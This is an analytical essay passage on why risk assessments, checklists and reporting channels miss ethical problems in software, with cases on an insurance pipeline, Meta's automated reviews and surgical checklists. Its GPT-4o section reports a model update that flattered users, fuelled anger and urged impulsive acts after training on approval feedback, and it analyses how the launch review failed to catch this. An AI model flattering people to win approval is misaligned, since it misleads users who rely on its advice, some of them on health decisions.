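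Agents may also leave a better written record than people do. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) cite an earlier finding that 34% of pull requests had no description. The 64 developers they surveyed valued descriptions that explain a change's purpose and how the code works, because these preserve the reasons for the change. An agent can write such a description every time, and a company can keep the agent's instructions and its notes on the options it considered. If the agent writes "rows with invalid dates are discarded", people can easily read and search for a fact that a human author might have left out.

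A fluent description can still be wrong, and reviewers in the survey had trouble checking plausible code without reliable information about the project. The description may also give only the engineering reason for a change. An agent with no information about the hospital will report that it discarded the rows to stop the crash, which is true but doesn't help the reviewer see the danger.

AI systems can also review code, but they focus on different things than human reviewers do. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 75.9% of reviews by the AI tool CodeRabbit concerned how the code functioned and 24.1% its longer-term quality, roughly the reverse of the human pattern. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) likewise found that automated tools commented on design, documentation and maintainability much less often than people did. These figures don't measure how often the tools'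 comments are right. Still, a tool that concentrates on behaviour may be more likely than a hurried colleague to point out that the import discards data without reporting it. To explain that this could hurt a patient, the tool would need information about where the data came from.

The person who instructs the agent may be able to supply that knowledge. Reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* paid particular attention to this person's expertise when deciding whether to trust AI-written code. If a product manager who works with the hospital writes the request and mentions that the rows are patients' records, the agent has both facts when it decides what to do with a bad date. It might set the record aside for a nurse to correct. If the manager thinks of the job only as fixing a crash, they may not mention the hospital at all.

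## Risk assessments and launch reviews

A code reviewer who sees only 20 changed lines of a data import may never learn that the rows are medical records. A risk assessment covers the whole product and usually includes questions about who will use it and how it could hurt them, so it should be a better place to notice that the import might lose the record of a patient's allergy.

A typical risk assessment has four steps. Someone on the product team describes the system. The team lists the ways it could cause harm, sometimes with help from a specialist. The team then rates each harm for likelihood and severity, often on scales of 1 to 5, and multiplies the two numbers. Finally, a reviewer approves the product, asks for changes or turns it down. A launch review takes place shortly before release and usually draws on test results as well.

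A system description can omit details because its author includes only what seems relevant. A developer might write "imports patient records every night" and not mention that the system discards rows with bad dates, because handling bad data is a routine part of any import. The reviewer then knows that the data is medical but not that some of it is lost.

The assessment may also come too early. Companies often assess a product while it is still a plan, when changes are easy, but a developer may not write the function that drops records until four months later. Gogoll sees the same problem in teams that build software in short cycles. Even if they discuss ethics carefully before they start, that discussion loses its value as developers make new decisions that nobody has considered. If a company waits until the product is finished, it may already have promised customers a release date.

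Risk ratings leave out the reasons behind them. If a team gives a harm from a data import a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4, the harm scores 8. A reviewer can't tell from that score whether the team tested the import with a thousand bad rows or couldn't think how it might go wrong. A form can have a space for reasons, but someone with 50 products to review will probably start with the highest scores, and a harm that nobody thought of has no score.

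### The insurance pipeline

Gogoll's insurance example, in which neighbourhood data brings race into the prices, shows how such a form can fail. The data engineers' pipeline combines customers' purchase history, geographic data and credit scores into a risk score. It has no field for race, but a step called geocoding matches each address to a census block, a small area for which the US census publishes population figures. Each of the five groups involved knows something that matters:

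| Group | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Data engineers | The census-block data goes into the score and correlates strongly with race and income |
| Actuaries, who estimate the insurer's risks | The score helps set prices for health and life insurance |
| Lawyers | Many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race, but the law on stand-ins for race is unclear |
| Marketing | The company advertises "AI-driven fairness" |
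| Management | The company wants to avoid stand-ins, for ethical reasons and for its reputation |

Suppose an engineer answers "What data does the system use?" with "purchase history, geographic data and credit scores", and "Does it use race or another protected characteristic?" with "no". The team rates unfair discrimination 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which multiply to a score of 8. The company sends only scores above 12 to its lawyers, so the system passes without legal review.

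Nobody has lied, but "geographic data" could mean a sales region or a detailed profile of the customer's neighbours, and the reviewer has no reason to ask which. Likelihood is also an odd thing to rate here, because the geocoding step affects prices every day, unlike an accident that may or may not happen. The score of 2 only reflects how likely the team thinks it is that their system discriminates.

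This can happen without any data on an individual's race. In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 customers in each of two neighbourhoods. The first has 800 Black customers and 200 white customers, and the second has 100 Black customers and 900 white customers. The model adds $20 a month to every bill in the first neighbourhood. Black customers then pay an average of $17.78 extra a month, and white customers pay $3.64.

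A better question for the form would be "How closely does each input, including anything derived from an address, correlate with race, and how does it change what different groups pay?" A data engineer would have to answer the first half, because only the engineers know what the geocoding step adds. The engineer may not know how a score becomes a price, so an actuary would have to help with the second half.

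They would also need some information about race, which companies often lack. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) report in *Minimum Viable Ethics* that people working on AI ethics have used language, region and zip code as substitutes. The insurer is better placed than most, since the census figures that cause the problem can also help measure it. The estimate would assume that the insurer's customers resemble their neighbours.

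The engineer could answer the question without knowing about the advertising or the law. Whoever wrote the form needed to know that an address can stand in for race, but not that this pipeline had a geocoding step. If the engineers added that step after the assessment, the earlier answer would not cover it, so the company would have to ask again whenever a team added a new data source.

Somebody then has to act on the answer. Gogoll describes what might happen if the engineer raised the concern without being asked. Colleagues might request a disparate impact analysis, which tests whether a system affects one group more than another. They might pass the matter to the lawyers, who don't understand the geocoding step and advise the team to "proceed with caution". Or they might reply that the team only builds the model and the actuaries decide how to use it.

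A manager will find it harder to dismiss a gap between $17.78 and $3.64 than an engineer's unease. Gogoll is therefore too critical of measurement in counting the request for an analysis among the ways a concern loses force, on the grounds that it turns an objection to the design into a measurement task. The numbers would not settle whether the prices were fair, since an actuary might reply that customers in the first neighbourhood really do cost more to insure, but the people who have to decide would see that disagreement. The analysis becomes a way to set the concern aside if nobody says in advance how large a gap would stop the launch.

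### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described one of its failed launch reviews. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

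OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During part of training, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to favor responses that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

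Before the release, OpenAI reviewed the model in several ways:

- Offline evaluations tested it on prepared sets of tasks, including maths, coding, chat and personality.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced employees talked with the model to get a feel for how it behaved.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
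- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions and habits with those of other users.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable results, and decided to launch the model.

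By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then revised its review. It added sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an early trial phase for some updates in which volunteers could give feedback, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, the company had an evaluation of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that could block a model even from internal use.

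The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped make the model sycophantic. A model trained to get approval will probably get it in a test too, so a larger test might only have made OpenAI more confident.

The reviewers also gave too little weight to how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI later described as one of its biggest lessons. Excessive praise for a recipe is merely annoying, but the same enthusiasm could be dangerous for someone thinking of stopping their medication.

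### Not put into words, or not acted on?

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. If so, part of the problem was tacit knowledge, because the testers sensed something they had not yet named. But they did tell OpenAI that something was wrong, and the company overruled them after considering their view.

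In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) suggest that the testers were more precise than this. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. The April version, which staff called HH, won the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good performance figures than to the team's concerns.

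Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding in the review. OpenAI may also have understated how clearly its staff had seen the problem. How clearly the testers saw it matters for Gogoll's argument. If they had only a vague feeling, a better vocabulary or a specific test might have changed the decision. If they had already named the problem, the company mainly needed a rule about when their judgement could stop a launch.

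The missing test was one for sycophancy. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, had developed such an evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own when it released HH. Some of the context had also reached OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In March, he had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into it.

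Gogoll's idea of credibility attenuation fits only loosely, because these testers were speaking about what OpenAI employed them to judge. They seem to have lost because they had only impressions to set against the other side's numbers. The developer and blogger Simon Willison likewise thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

OpenAI's choice was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. Testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that caused no trouble, and a company that stopped every launch because someone felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI's actions after the problem was widely known are better evidence of its priorities. It restored a version that Altman also described as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose improvements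 in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT users kept some access to GPT-4o until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

### Automated reviews at Meta

After its failure, OpenAI said it would rely more on people's judgement. At the time, Meta was handing much of its product review to software. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) drew on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments.

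Until then, human reviewers considered whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content, and a team could not launch without their approval. Under the new procedure, the product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launching, the team confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, for example when a project involves new risks or the team wants more advice.

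Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the automated decisions. But the documents indicated that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation, which she thought could reduce duplicated work, since people can do only so much in a given time, but she wanted human checks on it. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *Does Meta Care About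 User Safety?* that an assessor has to understand the context in which people will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as its technical structure.

The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reported that Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team in October 2025. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would continue to review products with high or novel risks.

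By March 2026, AI was at the core of the programme. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could begin. The AI system now fills in much of the paperwork, compares products with a library of policies and regulations, and looks for problems while developers are still writing the code. In most cases it makes a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. Protti does not say whether they check every decision or only a sample, and he gives no figures for how many problems the system finds or misses.

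The questionnaire is the weak point. A team that thinks of its 72-hour cache as a way to make the product faster will describe it that way, if it mentions the cache at all. The system may then rate the project low-risk, and nobody who knows about the deletion promise will see the project before launch. An auditor who reads the same questionnaire later will probably reach the same conclusion.

Software that reads the code could improve on a risk assessment, because it can find a cache that the team left out of the assessment or added later and check it against hundreds of data protection laws. It would still lack some context, such as how teenagers use a feature when their parents are not looking.

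Human review also has weaknesses at this scale. If Meta conducted 30,000 reviews a year and each took ten hours, they would occupy about 170 people full-time. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, argues that companies are adopting generative AI faster than central reviewers can keep up. The alternative to an automated review may therefore be a hurried human one. To find out which misses more, Meta could run both on the same sample of products and compare the results with what happened after launch.

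### Legal risk and product quality

Even a careful reviewer may be unable to change a product. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. At the companies with more established procedures, product teams had to pass several checkpoints before a release. One participant described the ethics review as another thing teams went through, along with privacy, accessibility and security reviews.

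The participants had much more influence over what their companies measured than over how the companies responded to the results. One had helped add a fairness measure to a company's product-testing platform, but said that getting people to act on it was harder. Another had three months to work on a major product before launch and recalled the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures.

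Ethics staff therefore learned to tie their concerns to things product teams already cared about. The most effective argument was that the law required a change. According to one participant, a single lawyer who said so could override executives, however much they disagreed. Other staff argued that a fairer product would work better and keep more customers, or waited for a public crisis, when managers briefly gave them more control.

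The assessments narrow to legal compliance and product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version a company can release. One participant who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to get a problem fixed if it posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would make the product perform much worse.

The insurance pipeline would fall into this category. The lawyers can't give a firm "no", because the law on stand-ins for race is unclear, and the census-block data counts as a quality improvement because it makes the predictions more accurate. The GPT-4o update passed in much the same way, since users liked it and the safety test results gave no reason to block it.

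Fixing problems that affect few people is also hard to justify, because product teams look at how many users a change will reach. Some fixes protect the company but harm other people. One participant described decisions to block or change a model's output when it contained certain words for people's identities. This reduced the risk of an embarrassing answer, but it could also erase those groups from the model's output.

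The interviews support two explanations of why assessments fail. Several participants said that documentation was incomplete or that nobody fully understood a model because its original developers had left, which is the kind of missing knowledge Gogoll has in mind. But some who worked on generative AI said that their companies had known about certain problems before they dominated the news and had not made them a priority, so more reporting would not have helped in those cases.

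The study reports only one side of these disputes. A product manager who overruled an ethics team might say that the team's case was weak or that the decision was a reasonable compromise. The study is also too small to establish how common each problem is, and the industry has changed a lot since 2023. But its findings agree with other interview research. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) found that ethics is hard to quantify, so it is easy to put off when a company rewards staff for meeting numerical targets.

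### Obliging people to ask, and keeping a record

Assessments have a clear advantage over waiting for somebody to speak up because they oblige people to ask. Ahlawat and colleagues found that where a review was a normal part of every release, product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Senior leaders seemed to read the documents closely, and some questioned whether a team had picked only its most flattering data. The insurance engineer who finds a question about race on a form does not need the courage to start an awkward conversation, or even to have realized that there might be something to discuss.

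An assessment also creates a record that remains after the engineer leaves. If the insurer's form includes a date and a list of data sources, a later reviewer can see that the company approved "geographic data" before the geocoding step existed. If OpenAI recorded its reasons each time it overruled its testers, it could learn how often the testers had been right. A record makes it harder for a company to say it did not know about a problem. That is good for the public, but it may tempt managers to keep certain words out of the documents, as GM did with "stall".

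*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that laws in California and New York now require developers of the most advanced AI models to assess catastrophic risks from using those models internally. Developers must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have much freedom over what to include, and the duty would probably not extend to a chatbot that flatters its users. But developers can no longer choose whether to assess the risks that the laws do cover.

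Evidence that such procedures improve products is limited. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics audit by an outside firm. Such an audit compares what an organisation does with principles it has already adopted, so it is more formal than most product reviews. Mökander concluded that these audits have significant limitations but help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks. The study covers a single company, which also funded the research.

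Mökander also warns that an audit can do more harm than good if it gives people a false sense of security. A reviewer could reduce that danger by listing what the assessment did not examine. On the insurer's form, the reviewer might note that nobody had checked what "geographic data" contained.

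## Compliance checklists

The people who write a compliance checklist decide in advance what matters and include an item for each point. The person completing it only has to recognise whether an item applies, whereas a team filling in a risk assessment has to think of the harms itself.

Asking people to report anything ethically relevant is circular, because they must already know what is relevant. A compliance checklist avoids this problem because its questions are specific. A developer can answer "Do any log files contain unencrypted passwords?" by looking at the logs, without knowing who might read them or which law they break. The people who wrote the checklist used their knowledge of the context to choose the question, and thousands of developers can benefit from that knowledge without meeting them.

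A checklist helps only with the kinds of problem that the people who wrote it anticipated. If no item covers rounding, a payment system that rounds in the company's favour can pass with every box ticked. Even a problem the list covers can be missed if the wrong person answers the item.

### The cache passes

Suppose a company's launch checklist includes the item "Is user data deleted on request?" A compliance manager sends it to the team that owns the deletion function. A developer there submits a test request, sees the user's records disappear from the main database, and truthfully ticks "yes".

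The cache belongs to another team, which built it to make pages load faster. Nobody sends that team the checklist item about deletion, because nobody thinks of the cache as a place where user data must be deleted. Copies of the user's data stay in the cache for another 72 hours, and the completed form records that the product complies.

The company may now be worse off than if it had not asked. In the earlier example, its lawyer thought there was a 10% chance that some copy of the data remained after a deletion request. After seeing a signed "yes", the lawyer might lower that estimate to 2%, even though the developer who signed didn't know about the cache.

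Rewording the item would help:

| Item | When it reveals the cache | What its author has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is user data deleted on request? | Only if the person answering happens to think of the cache | Users can ask for deletion |
| Is user data deleted from every system that stores it? | If the person answering knows all those systems | Companies often keep several copies of data |
| How long do caches, backups and logs keep user data after a deletion request? | If the item reaches the cache's owner | Caches can keep data after a deletion |
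| Does the profile cache still keep data for 72 hours after a deletion request? | Always | This cache has this problem |

Anyone who could write the last item could ask the team to fix the cache. The third is more useful because its author doesn't need to know about this cache, only that caches have caused trouble before, perhaps at another company. Checklists can improve this way after each failure, but somebody has to discover the first failure by other means.

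The third item also has gaps. If the company has trained an AI model on users' messages, the model may retain some of what they wrote, and a developer could fully answer the question about caches, backups and logs without mentioning the model. The second item is broad enough to cover the model, but answering it fully requires someone who knows every place where the company's data ends up.

### Where checklists should work

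Gogoll distinguishes two kinds of ethical concern, following a 2026 book he wrote with N. Zuber. Techno-generic values arise from the technology itself, wherever people use it. Examples are fairness in a machine-learning classifier and robustness in an autonomous system. Domain-specific values belong to a field of use, such as healing in healthcare, students' agency in education and proportionality in law enforcement.

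A single checklist can deal with many techno-generic concerns. Any team that builds a classifier can compare its error rates for different groups of people, and the checklist's author can ask for this without knowing what the classifier is for. But whoever chooses the groups and interprets the result does need to know its purpose.

A general checklist is less likely to help with domain-specific concerns, because the people who wrote it probably didn't have a specific setting like a hospital in mind. But a hospital could write its own item, such as "What happens to a patient's record if the import can't read the date?" The developer could answer in a sentence, and a nurse would see why the answer mattered. So checklists can work for domain-specific concerns, as long as someone who knows the domain helps write them.

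The cache case involves both kinds of knowledge. A general checklist item can lead someone to give the lawyer the 72-hour figure, but the lawyer still has to compare it with the contract.

Gogoll doubts that adding a checklist to engineers' existing habits of thought is enough. He wants them to stop treating "technical" and "ethical" as separate categories, so that they can recognise a caching decision as an ethical one. This is a fair point about problems missing from the checklist, but when a problem is listed, engineers can see from the item itself that the technical decision is also an ethical one.

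In his interview with bidt, Gogoll also says that there is no concrete list of signs that software is morally questionable, but he names several, such as restricting people's freedom, suggesting that a machine is human or alive, and becoming involved in people's emotions. A team could learn something by checking its product against even these few.

### A checklist written to start conversations

In 2020, most checklists for AI ethics consisted of yes-or-no items. One item was whether a company had a process for assessing its product's risks, so a company with a poor process could truthfully answer "yes".

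Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with practitioners on a different checklist design in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They recruited 48 people working on 37 products, services or consulting projects at 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops, in which participants marked items that would be easy or difficult for their teams and suggested changes. Participants also discussed storyboards of how a company might use the checklist well or badly.

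At most of these companies, fairness work depended on a few committed people. One data scientist said that an engineer would occasionally notice something that looked unfair, and colleagues would discuss it and find a solution. Another participant thought part of the problem was that "people don't know what to ask", which is close to what Collins calls mismatched salience. Many participants wanted a checklist because it would help them avoid known mistakes and make fairness part of the official process. One explained that when a team is short of time, it drops unofficial work first.

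They also worried that teams would complete the list superficially. One compared it to security checklists, which had led people to believe they were safe once they had ticked every item. Another warned that teams could easily game any item with a numerical target.

The researchers therefore left out fixed thresholds and wrote items meant to start a discussion. One item directs a team to "scrutinize" its plans for harm to different groups and lists types of harm to consider, such as stereotyping or a service that works less well for some people. The team must also weigh the expected benefits against the harms for each group.

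A yes-or-no item is easy to answer, but a team can satisfy it without thinking. An instruction to scrutinise a system for harm leaves room for surprises, but the team needs to know more about the people affected, much as in an open risk assessment. Naming the types of harm partly describes what to look for. The list also includes items on consulting subject experts and affected groups, though most participants expected consultation to be difficult because they lacked the resources or suitable research methods.

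Participants wanted to adapt the list to their own products, usually with a product manager in charge. Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study of how teams do this, also observe that general-purpose checklists can be too unspecific to use. Adapting a list is risky, however, because the manager may remove an item that seems irrelevant. Airline pilots similarly sometimes skipped checks that they thought duplicated others, and missed critical actions as a result.

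The 2020 study is good evidence of what practitioners wanted from a checklist, at least among those interested enough in fairness to volunteer. It did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer. The code review experiment described earlier is a reason not to assume that it would, because adding a checklist to a simple instruction made no measurable difference.

### Developers who see only one module

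A person needs a view of the whole product to confirm that data is deleted from every system. Widder and Nafus (2022) argue in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that developers often lack this view. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects.

Programmers usually build software from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This makes large systems manageable, but a developer may know little about the modules next to their own. Widder and Nafus criticize many ethics checklists for assuming "panoptical" knowledge, as if everyone could see the entire system.

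One participant had to complete a privacy questionnaire so that his team could use an existing dataset to test speech recognition. He found some questions hard to answer, including how the company secured the storage, because that depended on the IT department. Unlike the developer of the deletion function, he at least realised that he didn't know. A form could let people answer "I don't know" and name someone who might, since they may guess if the only choices are "yes" and "no".

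The questions sometimes went to the wrong person. A user-experience researcher, who talked to customers, said that engineers often completed the ethics assessments and that doing so was not his role. A participant developing a body scanner was confused that some questions were about the statistical model while many others were about the wider business. Some teams gave the work to contractors, including writing a first model card, which describes an AI model's intended uses, training data and limitations.

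Building software from modules also makes it easier to leave a problem to someone else. One engineer assembled a translation system from existing components to demonstrate its speed and accuracy. He knew its translations might be biased but thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed it. If that client assumes the supplier has checked for bias, both can complete their checklists honestly without anyone testing the translations for bias.

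Bias and privacy still got more attention than other concerns, partly because scandals and laws had made them familiar and partly because people could treat them as separate tasks. One researcher on military AI worried about measurable bias inside cyber weapons, but less about how his customers chose targets, which fell outside his module.

These accounts come from 27 people, 26 of them men, so they can't show how common each problem is. An AI assistant with access to every team's code could now show a developer some of what they would otherwise miss, but it would not determine who was responsible for fixing the cache.

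### How fully people complete the forms

Recent studies of public AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, suggest that people often complete the technical parts of a form and write little in the rest. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of the models there had no model card. Many may be experiments or near-copies that few people use, so this figure probably makes the documentation of important models look worse than it is.

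*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 models that had model cards. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, how its developers evaluated it, and the computing power it needed. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model produces a given result.

A form can also be formally complete and still give the reader very little information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined AI bills of materials, which are structured records of a model's components and documentation. The records often included basic details and descriptions, but largely lacked meaningful descriptions and information about governance. An automatic check for empty fields would not distinguish a meaningful description from an uninformative one.

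This pattern fits Gogoll's view that developers know more about how a system works than about how people will use it. It also fits a simpler explanation, that developers write down what they already know and skip what takes more effort. These documents are also public and often voluntary. A company that required a completed form before launching a product would presumably get fuller answers, but not necessarily more informative ones.

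### The surgical checklist

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization designed a list of 19 items that surgical teams go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the list at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to Canada. It compares 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 treated afterwards.

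The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with serious complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients for whom staff carried out all six safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

Some of the items are simple checks, such as whether the staff have counted the sponges. Others require people to share what they know. Everyone introduces themselves by name and role, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetist raises any concerns specific to the patient. The whole team also has to know whether the patient has an allergy. That item combines what different people know, but it still depends on the facts being available. If a data import had dropped the allergy from the patient's record, the team could truthfully confirm that it knew of none, unless somebody asked the patient.

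The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than the checklist may have caused part of the improvement. For instance, staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

A much larger study found little change. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist from July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted one, covering more than 200,000 procedures:

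| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had a modest benefit. The drop in deaths, if real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the later period. The range of uncertainty ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which excludes a benefit as large as in the original study. Most of Ontario's procedures were also outpatient operations, in which deaths are rare.

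Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Urbach and colleagues suggest that staff may not have followed it properly. The province did not require formal team training, though nearly all the hospitals had some educational programme. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations.

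### Talking or ticking?

Researchers on each side debated these findings in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the original study, argued that the results depend on how a hospital introduces the checklist. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, with no such change in the state's other hospitals. Deaths fell further where staff reported greater improvements in teamwork. In England, the health service made the checklist compulsory without this support, and hospitals documented it thoroughly but used it properly only some of the time.

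David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that hospitals that can finish a demanding programme are probably better run in other ways. South Carolina as a whole had no significant fall in deaths. The only published randomised trial, at two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths, and critics have questioned its methods. Urbach and Dimick still wanted hospitals to keep using the checklist, because it improves teamwork and gives nurses a larger part in the discussion.

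Both sides accept that the checklist can help people talk to each other, but disagree about whether this saves many lives. The original study can't settle this because the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held the introductions and briefings. There is stronger evidence that a hospital can learn little about whether its patients are safer from a high completion rate. A software company should be equally cautious about what it infers from a completed checklist.

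Conversation is also harder to arrange in software. A surgical team is already in one room, whereas the people who own the deletion function and the cache may never have met. If they discussed "Is user data deleted on request?" with the company's lawyer, the cache's owner would only need to say that the cache keeps it for three days. But somebody would first have to know to invite the cache's owner.

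## Incident reports and speak-up channels

A developer can fill in an incident form or use a hotline without waiting for anyone to ask the right question. On an incident form, staff describe something that went wrong, or nearly did, so that a manager or safety team can investigate. A hotline takes concerns by phone or online, often anonymously. A protected disclosure is a report, usually about lawbreaking or a danger to the public, that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making.

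These channels can reveal problems that nobody put on a checklist, but they depend on the reporter's initiative. The owner of the 72-hour cache has to notice a problem, consider it worth reporting and be willing to report it. If no report arrives, the company can't tell which of these steps failed, and each needs a different remedy. If the developer sees nothing wrong with the cache, the company may need to brief them on privacy law, since a promise not to punish anyone wouldn't help. The briefing would do little if the developer stayed silent for fear of losing their job.

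### Harm that hospitals did not record

Silence is hard to study because researchers seldom know how many reports there should have been. Hospitals are an exception because they keep detailed records on every patient, so an outsider can look for harm in the records and then check whether the hospital knew about it.

The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) did this for its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. It took a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Medicare is the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Reviewers searched the patients' medical records and found 299 harm events. They counted "any undesirable clinical outcome" that came from medical care and not from the underlying disease, whether or not it was preventable (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025).

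The inspector general then surveyed the hospitals in 2023, and 154 of them answered questions about 266 of the events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of these events did not appear in any of the hospital's incident reporting or surveillance systems. Hospitals captured 94 events (35%), and their answers left the other 16% unclear, so they may have missed as many as 65%. They were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

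TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons that hospitals gave:

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Staff could not easily distinguish it from the patient's disease | 20% |
| Recording it was not standard practice | 16% |
| The system should have captured it | 8% |
| The harm appeared after the patient went home | 4% |

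Fierce Healthcare puts the share of missed events attributed to "not standard practice" at 18%, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* also gives 16%. Either way, staff did not see most of the missed events as harm or could not tell them apart from illness. The "standard practice" cases are a little different, because some hospitals only required reports of serious injury or death. A nurse there could recognise a lesser harm and correctly leave it unreported.

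Fear does not appear in the table, but this is only weak evidence that staff were unafraid. About five years after the events, the hospitals themselves answered the survey, and a hospital is unlikely to tell a government inspector that its nurses are afraid of their managers.

### Comparing 49% with 86%

HHS OIG reported in 2012 that hospitals missed 86% of harm events. In a memo accompanying its 2025 report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the office wrote that the fall to 49% "suggests improvement". Hospitals probably know more about the harm they cause than they used to, but the two figures measure different things.

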